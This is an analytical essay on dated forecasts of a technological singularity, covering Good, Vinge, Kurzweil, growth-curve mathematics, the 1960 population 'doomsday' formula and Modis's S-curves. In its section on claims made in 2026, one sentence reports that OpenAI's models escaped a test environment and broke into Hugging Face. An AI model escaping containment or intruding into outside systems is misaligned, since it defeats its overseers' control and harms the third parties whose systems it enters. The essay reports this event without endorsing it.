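# Forecasts of a technological singularity within about sixteen years, and their critics

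## What is claimed when someone says a singularity is near?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life beyond prediction. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for decades it was discussed mostly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists. In nearly all current versions, the main cause is artificial intelligence (AI), particularly superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Many versions also include a date. A singularity-style forecast is a dated claim that technology will radically transform most of human life within one to two decades.

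### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity", in this sense, comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, not quoting von Neumann, and his sentence doesn't mention a date or thinking machines. The worry von Neumann himself published, in a 1955 essay that Fortune put online as *Can we survive technology* (2013), was that the industrial revolution had been safe only while it had new territory to expand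 into, and that the territory had run out.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper published in 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good (1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

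Much depends on a remark that Good made in passing. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. This implies that machines would surpass human intelligence soon after reaching it, but Good gave no calculation to support his estimate. Nor did he show how much better each generation of machines would be than the last, although an intelligence explosion would die out if the gains shrank quickly enough. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

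Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made "the Singularity" a proper name. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and adds that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still a few years away.

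Vinge allowed for four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", interfaces so close that their users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them, while humans can simulate the tests in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations much faster still would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass other animals. Unusually for the genre, he also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complex design work, and the world would end up with very powerful computers but no runaway improvement.

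Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, gave the best-known dates. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The book predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a computer from a person by conversation alone, and that the singularity will come around 2045. Kurzweil reached the later date largely by extending the trend in computer hardware. He defines the singularity by the amount of change. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as saying that humans will by then have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines they have made.

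Kurzweil has not changed either date. His 2024 sequel keeps both, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that human-level AI would arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to Lee's (2026) Seoul Shinmun report, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다*. Keeping the dates fixed is to his credit, because a forecaster who postpones the deadline every year can never be proved wrong.

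Kurzweil forecasts human-level machines in 2029 and a singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. In a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, AI researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, which is sixteen years after 2026. The group uses the term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "About sixteen years" is therefore a fair label for the horizon of many of these forecasts. The match is partly a coincidence, though, because the survey's sixteen years end at something like human-level machines, where Kurzweil's begin. Adding Kurzweil's interval to the survey's date would put the singularity in 2058.

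### Three meanings

Much of the quarrel over the singularity comes from people using one word for different claims.

Ulam's sentence is about accelerating change in general, with technology changing life faster in each generation than in the one before. The change could have any cause, and humans could do all of the inventing. Vinge thought von Neumann had only "normal progress" in mind, which Vinge did not count as a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

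An intelligence explosion is a narrower claim about a mechanism, a feedback loop in which machines that can improve machines produce ever more capable successors. An observer could in principle check whether that loop is running. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates it from a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly. More speed need not mean more intelligence. Vinge illustrated this by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of thinking. Hutter also keeps "singularity" for its strict sense, an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time, and he thinks the laws of physics probably rule that out. But he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that progress towards them could still transform the world.

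The limit to prediction is a claim about the people making the predictions. Vinge called the singularity a point where existing models "must be discarded", and he reported that science-fiction writers, who imagine the future in detail for a living, were starting to feel an opaque wall across it. The limit is usually compared to the event horizon of a black hole, because light from inside the horizon cannot reach an outside observer.

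Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, drew on almost a decade of conferences and essays by believers and critics, and concluded that all careful accounts include acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. This usefully summarizes what most authors combine, but it does not show that the elements must go together. Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step looks no more important than earlier ones.

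Eden also found confusion over who becomes superintelligent. Accounts of superintelligent machines tend to be frightening, while accounts of humans becoming superintelligent by merging with machines, such as Kurzweil's, tend to be hopeful. The press often confuses the two. But the human version also worried one of Vinge's early readers, who warned him that enhancing individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite".

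If the singularity is a limit to prediction, nobody can know that life after it will be good, a problem enthusiasts seldom address. A forecaster who promises abundance after the singularity is claiming to predict what follows it, and so must be using the word in one of the other two senses.

### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several people who build AI systems began to describe the singularity as already happening. Elon Musk had been doing so since January and did so again in late July, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast that same month, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Altman said this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about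 at lunch without being serious, according to ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that none of the speakers had defined the term. His *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* considers several definitions and argues that none has been met. Technology has not escaped human control, he argues, because people can still switch these systems off. Humans have not merged with computers, and the future has not become impossible to foresee. No machine can do everything the best human experts can do, which is where Good's definition starts. Marcus also doubts that there will ever be one magic moment, because intelligence has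 many dimensions and AI has advanced much further on some than on others.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the singularity has arrived, but a much weaker one to a forecast that it will arrive within about sixteen years. Marcus doesn't really offer it as a reply to that forecast. He allows that superintelligence may come some day, and confidently rules it out only for this decade. He thinks "foothills" is the safer word.

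By contrast, an article from the University of Sydney says the term has a precise meaning, which it credits to Vinge. On this definition, a singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. This is narrower than what Vinge wrote, since two of his four routes involve enhanced humans. But the definition can be tested, and the evidence in mid-2026 suggested that it had not yet been met. Axios reported that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, although parts of the self-improvement loop were emerging.

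Altman's own version is harder to test, because it is difficult to say what would count against it. Fortune (2025) reported his June 2025 claim that humanity was past the event horizon. His essay of that month, "The Gentle Singularity", described a gradual change in which each new ability soon seems routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that, on this view, every new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has begun.

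The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the gradual view by comparing a singularity to a large black hole. In remarks reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that someone who falls in glides over the event horizon without noticing anything, but is then permanently cut off from the rest of the universe. By this analogy, the fact that life still seems ordinary doesn't show whether we have crossed into a singularity. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems.

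The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. From any point on an exponential curve, the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat. People anywhere on the curve can therefore feel that they are at the critical moment, so the feeling is not evidence of when a singularity would happen. Seth expects that people will recognise a singularity only in hindsight, if there is one.

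### The forecast as an argument

Most people who say a singularity is near mean that within one or two decades technology will transform most of human life for the better. This forecast matters more for what follows than the claims about 2026, and it requires four premises.

1. One measure of progress keeps rising. A single quantity, such as computing power per dollar or the general ability of AI systems, stands for technology as a whole, and its past rise continues.
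2. Progress speeds itself up. Better technology, above all better AI, shortens the wait for the next improvement.
3. New abilities spread quickly. What works in a laboratory reaches hospitals, firms, farms and governments within years.
4. The benefits have no ceiling. More capability goes on making lives better, without running into limits.

Forecasters extrapolate from a measure that has been rising, and they predict an early date because they expect progress to speed itself up. Neither claim implies a change in daily life unless the results leave the laboratory, and even quick spread changes little if the gains soon stop. Kurzweil comes closest to making all four claims. He said in April 2026 that medical progress now gives people back four months of life for every year they live, and that by 2032 it will give back the full year. For this to happen, researchers must find the treatments,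 patients must get them almost at once, and the treatments must keep working as bodies age.

Other forecasters claim less. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up the view common among AI safety researchers in three steps: AI soon automates most of the work of building better AI, this quickly yields superintelligence, and superintelligence transforms the world very shortly after it arrives. This view doesn't assume that the transformation will be pleasant. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, adds that their best arguments dispute the speed and scale of each step but not its direction. Direction may be what matters for long-range policy, but a dated forecast is mostly a claim about speed, so it is false if it is wrong by eighty years, even if the direction is right.

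A short horizon and a hopeful outlook are separate claims, and many people hold one without the other. Altman expects the outcome to be "hugely positive". Vinge, who had much the same mechanism in mind, listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome and suspected that it might not be the worst. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth perhaps a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, has one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. All of these writers take rising capability and self-acceleration seriously, and arguments against the optimists' last premise do not rebut the fears that some of them express.

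Critics dispute all four premises. They deny that a single number can measure technology or intelligence, that AI research can avoid being held back by its slow and scarce inputs, that whole economies adopt new tools within a few years, and that more capability keeps improving lives without limit.

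## How do growth curves produce a date?

Extending a rising curve to 2045 gives its projected height in that year. Predicting a singularity in 2045 requires something more, which depends on the kind of curve.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let x be the quantity that grows, such as computing power per dollar or the number of people alive, and let dx/dt be the speed at which it grows.

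In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the size: dx/dt = kx. The quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant (about fourteen years at 5 per cent). It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, and no date on the curve is special. The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis explained in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the "knee" where the curve seems to turn sharply upwards is an artefact of the drawing, because the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

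In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx^(1+e), where e is greater than zero. The percentage growth rate rises as x rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and x reaches infinity after 1/(e·k·x₀^e) years, where x₀ is the starting value. If x starts at 1 and initially grows by 5 per cent a year, it reaches infinity in 20 years when e = 1 and in 200 years when e = 0.1. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on e, which forecasters have to estimate from imperfect data.

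In logistic growth, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M), where M is a ceiling. While x is tiny compared with M, the bracket is almost 1, so growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when x is half of M, then slows towards zero as x approaches M.

The table starts all three curves at 1, with initial growth of about 5 per cent a year.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic (e = 1) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
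| 10 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 | 2.09 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 40 | 7.39 | – | 6.95 |
| 100 | 148 | – | 60 |

Growth can also be faster than any exponential and still have no date at which it becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the example dx/dt = x·log(x). Its solution is a double exponential, which overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Ord's general test is to add up the time that each small step in x takes, all the way to infinity. If the total is finite, the curve has a singular date. Economists usually model growth with powers of x, and in that family every curve that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity at a finite date, so it is easy to assume that all faster-than-exponential growth does the same.

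Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The modellers claim that a hyperbola fits part of the growth path better than an exponential does, and that growth switches to some other pattern before the curve reaches infinity. This is a reasonable defence, since capability could increase vastly even in a short time. But it makes the year of infinity only the latest time by which the model must have failed, and the model doesn't show how far capability will have advanced by then.

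A forecaster can get a date by choosing a level on a growth curve and finding the year the curve reaches it, as Kurzweil did, or by fitting a hyperbola and finding the year it goes to infinity.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the law holds that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but each new one builds on the last, and the whole sequence keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil traces this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He gets the date from a much more modest calculation about computers, which AI Impacts reconstructed from his 2005 book.

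1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world was spending about $10¹¹ a year on computing when he wrote, and will spend $10¹² a year by 2030.
3. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, so the world will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity every year.
4. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. (This works out at 10¹⁶ per brain for ten billion people.)
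5. In the early 2030s, then, one year's new machines will match the whole of humanity. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks it will not yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. One year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today, and this he does count.

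The weakest point is the choice of a billion. AI Impacts says it is unclear why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not transform society but exceeding it a billionfold would. It suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened.

When doublings come quickly, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only a few years. If Kurzweil's estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, machines need only ten more doublings to make up the difference.

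But his dates require the computing power available for the same money to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ computations per second between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings, or one every five or six months. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles regularly, has a doubling time of about two years. At that pace, thirty doublings would take sixty years, and the singularity would fall around 2090. The 2045 date therefore requires more than ordinary exponential growth, because the doubling time itself must get shorter.

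The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the progress of hardware, so nothing in the argument ensures that the software will be ready in time. (It also notes that he compares brains with the computers built in one year instead of all the computers in existence, which probably matters little.)

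Anyone who forecasts a date by extending an exponential curve has to choose a threshold. For example, people who extrapolate the length of task that AI systems can complete must decide what length would count as transformative.

### Dates at infinity

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Bess extrapolates Kurzweil's claims about accelerating progress. Kurzweil holds that all the technological progress of the twentieth century would take only twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. On Bess's reading, progress then doubles in fourteen years, again in seven, again in three and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. After fifteen doublings, a little under 28 years, a doubling takes about eight hours. Growth that speeds up this way is hyperbolic, and this curve reaches infinity in 2028. Bess presents it as proof that exponential growth becomes absurd, but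 the doubling time in exponential growth is constant.

Ord shows why Bess's objection still holds against hyperbolic growth. Such growth feeds on itself in a cycle, as when better machines design better machines or more people have more children. The curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero. If any step has a minimum duration, growth may still be very fast, but it will not reach infinity at any finite date.

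In an essay dated January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, the American historian Henry Adams used shrinking intervals to calculate dates. He proposed that each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years. The electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and the "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025. Fisher and Severini, who treat Adams as a forerunner of Kurzweil, mention only the 2025 date.

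Adams's rule has no scientific value, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Measured in months, his mechanical phase lasts 3,600, the next phase lasts 60, and history ends in 1905. Adams suggested that thought might afterwards master "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale" or settle into a long stationary period.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, made a far more serious attempt in Science in 1960, fitting a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

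They also had a reason to expect one. Among most animals, crowding increases competition and slows growth. Humans communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature, and von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that its growth rate would rise with its size. In the notation used above, e comes out at about 1. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls the model "surprisingly accurate". The fitted formula for the number of people N in year t was

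N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

According to the paper, the bottom of the fraction reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, and N becomes infinite. The formula missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent on average, and the paper gives the date a margin of five and a half years either way. It calculates that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

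| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Early October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the formula underestimated the world's population. In 1987, Umpleby published a follow-up paper in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found the population still ahead in 1994. According to the web article *End of the world in 2026?*, the population did not fall below the curve until around 2000.

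The growth rate showed much earlier that the forecast was failing. The formula requires the rate to rise every year, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. By 1980 the formula required 2.1 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8. The total population stayed above the forecast for another decade and a half only because it was already ahead. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well long after growth had stopped following the formula.

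*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the missing limit on resources. A sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit and gets a reasonable fit. But the fit does not show that shortages caused the slowdown, and growth slowed while most of the world was becoming richer and better fed. Modis argues more convincingly that rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. He adds that only China imposed birth control nationwide by law. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted governments to cut the birth rate to about half its level, but births fell mostly without such intervention.

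The formula would have failed before November 2026 even if people had gone on wanting large families. It makes each doubling of the population take about half of the time left before that date, so from May 2025 the population would have had to double within nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This limit is a simple example of Ord's minimum loop time.

The margin of five and a half years was also misleading because it allowed for scatter in the data but not for the possibility that the formula was the wrong kind of curve. Even if a hyperbola is the right curve, the date is uncertain. According to the web article, an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99 also fits the data reasonably well and puts doomsday in about 2100.

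### Modis and the S-curve

Modis objects to Kurzweil that forecasters who see an exponential are looking at the early part of an S-curve. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) states as a general rule that every exponential describing a real growth process is part of a logistic curve. Modis derives the logistic from a simple law, that the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. A rumour, for example, spreads this way through the people who have not yet heard it.

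A logistic curve and its matching exponential are almost identical at first. When the logistic process has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential is 1 per cent higher. At 10 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 11 per cent, and at half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high. Modis judges that most people would call a 15 per cent gap significant. The gap reaches that size when the process is at about 13 per cent of its ceiling. With the scatter in the 1960 population data, the gap would hardly show until the process had passed about a fifteenth of its ceiling. For most of a technology's early history, better statistics cannot settle whether growth will level off, because both curves fit the data.

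His best example is American oil. An exponential fits total production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does. The exponential fits worse than the logistic only when later years are included.

This is a strong argument against treating a good exponential fit as evidence that growth will continue. Modis also claims to know roughly where the ceilings are. He argues that a technology begins to have a serious impact on society when it reaches 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling. Kurzweil says that many technologies are at this stage now, and Modis concludes that they can grow only another seven- to fourteenfold, far too little for a singularity.

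But if we cannot tell from early data whether growth has a ceiling, we cannot tell how high that ceiling is either. When Modis fits an S-curve to world population since 1900, he gets a ceiling below 10 billion. When he starts from the time of Christ, he gets 1.75 trillion. He cites an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent for the larger figure, which does not come close to covering the difference. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis fairly criticizes Kurzweil and his followers for failing to estimate uncertainties, but the same criticism applies to his own ceilings.

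Several of Modis's ceilings turned out to be much too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, released ten years later, has 80 billion, though it is a graphics processor rather than a general-purpose one. Modis also expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of people in the United States, not much above 67 per cent in the European Union and, for a time, 33 per cent in the rest of the world. By the mid-2020s, more than 90 per cent of Americans and Europeans were online, as was about two thirds of the world's population as a whole.

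Modis and Kurzweil also disagree about 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, which Modis collected and Kurzweil used. The milestones come closer and closer together. Modis assumes that they are all equally important, and he defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter wait means a larger change. If change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, which is again hyperbolic growth in calendar time, the next five milestones after the internet should have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there should have been one every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. If change follows a logistic pattern, the next two should come in 2033 and 2078. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) repeats the comparison.

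The exponential version has failed, because world-changing milestones did not arrive every six days in 2022. The logistic version has not done especially well either. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the missing milestone, ten years earlier than Modis's curve had forecast. With AI included and the analysis limited to human history, he expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052 instead of 2078. Because the forecast moved by more than a quarter of a century after one new event, its dates are not very reliable.

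Milestones also may not measure anything, because people choose them. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 entries in the 2025 list, which Modis checked and edited. In the 2012 chapter he admitted that the crowding might be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone had told him, for example, that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list. If memory explains the crowding, the data support neither his curve nor Kurzweil's.

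### Does a new S-curve always begin?

Kurzweil accepts that exponentials eventually bend. According to Modis, he has two replies, and the simpler one is that the bend will come too long after the singularity to matter. This is logically sound, because a logistic curve with a ceiling a trillion times above its present height is in practice an exponential. But the reply needs evidence that the ceiling is high enough. There is some evidence of this for computing, since today's machines are still very far from the physical limits that Hutter discussed.

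His more interesting reply is that when one technology flattens, another takes over and starts a new S-curve. Computing provides good evidence for this. The rapid rise in processor clock speeds ended in the mid-2000s, but designers put several processors on one chip and performance kept improving. A forecaster who had fitted a logistic curve to clock speeds would have predicted their plateau correctly but underestimated how much computers would continue to improve.

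Modis answers that a series of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, Italy built its railways in three, and both series ended. He thinks observers can tell how close the end is from how quickly products replace one another, because the small curves get shorter as the large one nears completion. In his example, a worker loading computers onto trucks notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and concludes that the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. But Modis's figures are symmetrical, so the small curves are equally short when the large one is about 13 per cent complete. The worker therefore also needs to know whether the period of long product lives is over.

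Kurzweil does not explain in his reply when the next curve will begin. A chain of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only if each successor arrives on time and multiplies the total by as much as the last one did. Modis's example of American oil shows how late a successor can be. Annual output peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades, roughly as one would expect if total production followed an S-curve. Hydraulic fracturing then made shale deposits profitable to drill, and output passed the old record in 2018. A new curve did begin, as Kurzweil would expect, but output took 48 years to return to its previous peak, three times the length of a sixteen-year forecast.

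## Does the pace of computing carry over to the rest of technology?

Kurzweil bases his forecast about bodies, minds and daily life on a calculation about computers. This relies on the first premise of a singularity-style forecast, the one-dimensional progress assumption that one rising curve represents all of technology. If medicine, energy and transport improve at their own slower rates, computers could do everything he expects by 2045 and most of life could still look familiar.

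### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that singularity forecasting "extrapolates an extrapolation". In his account, forecasters extend Moore's law indefinitely, although the chip industry has always expected it to run into physical limits, and then apply the same curve to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind.

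Extending a curve is risky even within one field. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plotted the length of the working part of the genome against the date when each major group of organisms appeared. The points fit an exponential curve well, with a doubling time of about 376 million years. Extending the curve back to a single unit of DNA puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than five billion years before the Earth formed. Sharov and Gordon argued that the rate had been steady enough to justify this extension and concluded that life came from elsewhere, but it is simpler to suppose that the rate had not been that steady.

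Extending Moore's law to another field is riskier still, because the law held partly through the deliberate effort of chip makers, who adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to stay on schedule. Nordmann's example is the "lab on a chip", a device that gets many more measurements from a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts saw it as a second Moore's law that would transform medical diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already have more data than they can use. To detect disease much earlier, they first need advances in pathology and physiology, which faster chips do not provide. Limited knowledge of the body is a bottleneck that holds back diagnosis however abundant the data become.

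Nordmann also denied that technology had been speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the information age and the contraceptive pill, but he thought other new technologies had changed his life much less.

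Lists of inventions are weak evidence because, as with Modis's milestones, somebody has to choose the entries. One reader of Nordmann's article wrote that he had agreed with it until he listed what had changed since 1957, from pacemakers and container shipping to satellite navigation. The mortality figure is better evidence, but a country that has already prevented most child deaths cannot repeat the achievement. The same reader's more serious objection was that a history of acceleration would support the singularity forecast, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. If computers become powerful enough to run AI that improves itself, he argued, it hardly matters whether technological progress sped up or slowed down in the twentieth century.

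### Brain implants and the speed of speech

Nordmann's most testable example was the brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into text or commands. People could send 2 bits a minute through one in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts argued that if this rate continued, communication from brain to computer would be as fast as speech by 2020.

Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, or roughly 800 letters, so the devices had to become 160 times faster in fourteen years. That meant doubling their speed every 23 months, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. Extrapolating from the devices' own data gives different forecasts. Their speed had doubled every 11 months between 2002 and 2006, and at that rate they would have matched the speed of speech by about 2013. If they had instead gained another 38 bits every four years, they would have reached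 about four words a minute by 2020.

The forecast failed. Before 2023 the record for communicating through a brain implant was 18 words a minute, about a ninth of the speed of conversation. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) report in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* that they implanted electrodes in a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that paralyses the muscles. As she tried to say a sentence, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound she was attempting, and a language model worked out the most probable words. She reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 23.8 per cent of the words were wrong. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* describes another team's device, which reached 78 words a minute with a 25 per cent error rate.

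From 2006 to 2023, the top speed of communication through brain implants rose about 78-fold, doubling every 2.7 years, counting both correct and incorrect words. This is slower than Moore's law but much faster than most technologies improve. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reported that two people with a newer implant typed at up to 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements. Reliability outside the laboratory has improved too. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a man with ALS used a speech implant for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months, mostly at home with only his caregivers' help. He rated 79 per cent of his sentences correct or mostly correct.

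Nordmann was right about 2020 but partly wrong about the obstacle. He thought the devices would stay slower than speech because sending each bit took great concentration, and that removing this limit would require much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. Willett and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by decoding the commands to the lips, tongue and jaw that the participant produced by trying to talk. Software learned the correspondence from 10,850 sentences. Researchers have since decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with 74 per cent accuracy, according to The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts*.

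This success also shows why the growth should level off. A device that reads attempted speech can't go much faster than a person can form sentences, so continuing the doubling beyond 160 words a minute would require a different kind of device.

### Rates of improvement outside computing

In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the energy historian Vaclav Smil found that the long-run rate of improvement in energy, materials and transport is mostly 1.5 to 3 per cent a year. The "curse" is that the success of microchips has led people to expect similar progress everywhere.

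The table adds a few other rates to Smil's. The figure for new drugs comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), and the solar and battery figures are rounded from long-run price records.

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Years to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | +41% | 2 |
| Price of lithium-ion battery cells | 1991–2018 | −13% | 5 |
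| Price of solar panels per watt | 1976–2019 | −12% | 5 |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | +5.6% | 12 |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | since 1958 | about 0 | – |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 27 |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | +2.5% | 28 |
| US corn yield | since 1950 | +2% | 35 |
| Energy needed per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 41 |
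| New US drugs per unit of research effort | 1970–2014 | −3.5% | 20 |

Over sixteen years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 256-fold, while one that grows by 2 per cent a year gains only 37 per cent. Travel speed is a clear example of slow growth. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few per cent faster than the 707 did, though a forecaster in 1958 who extended the trend of the previous 58 years would have expected airliners to cross oceans at more than 30,000 kilometres an hour by now.

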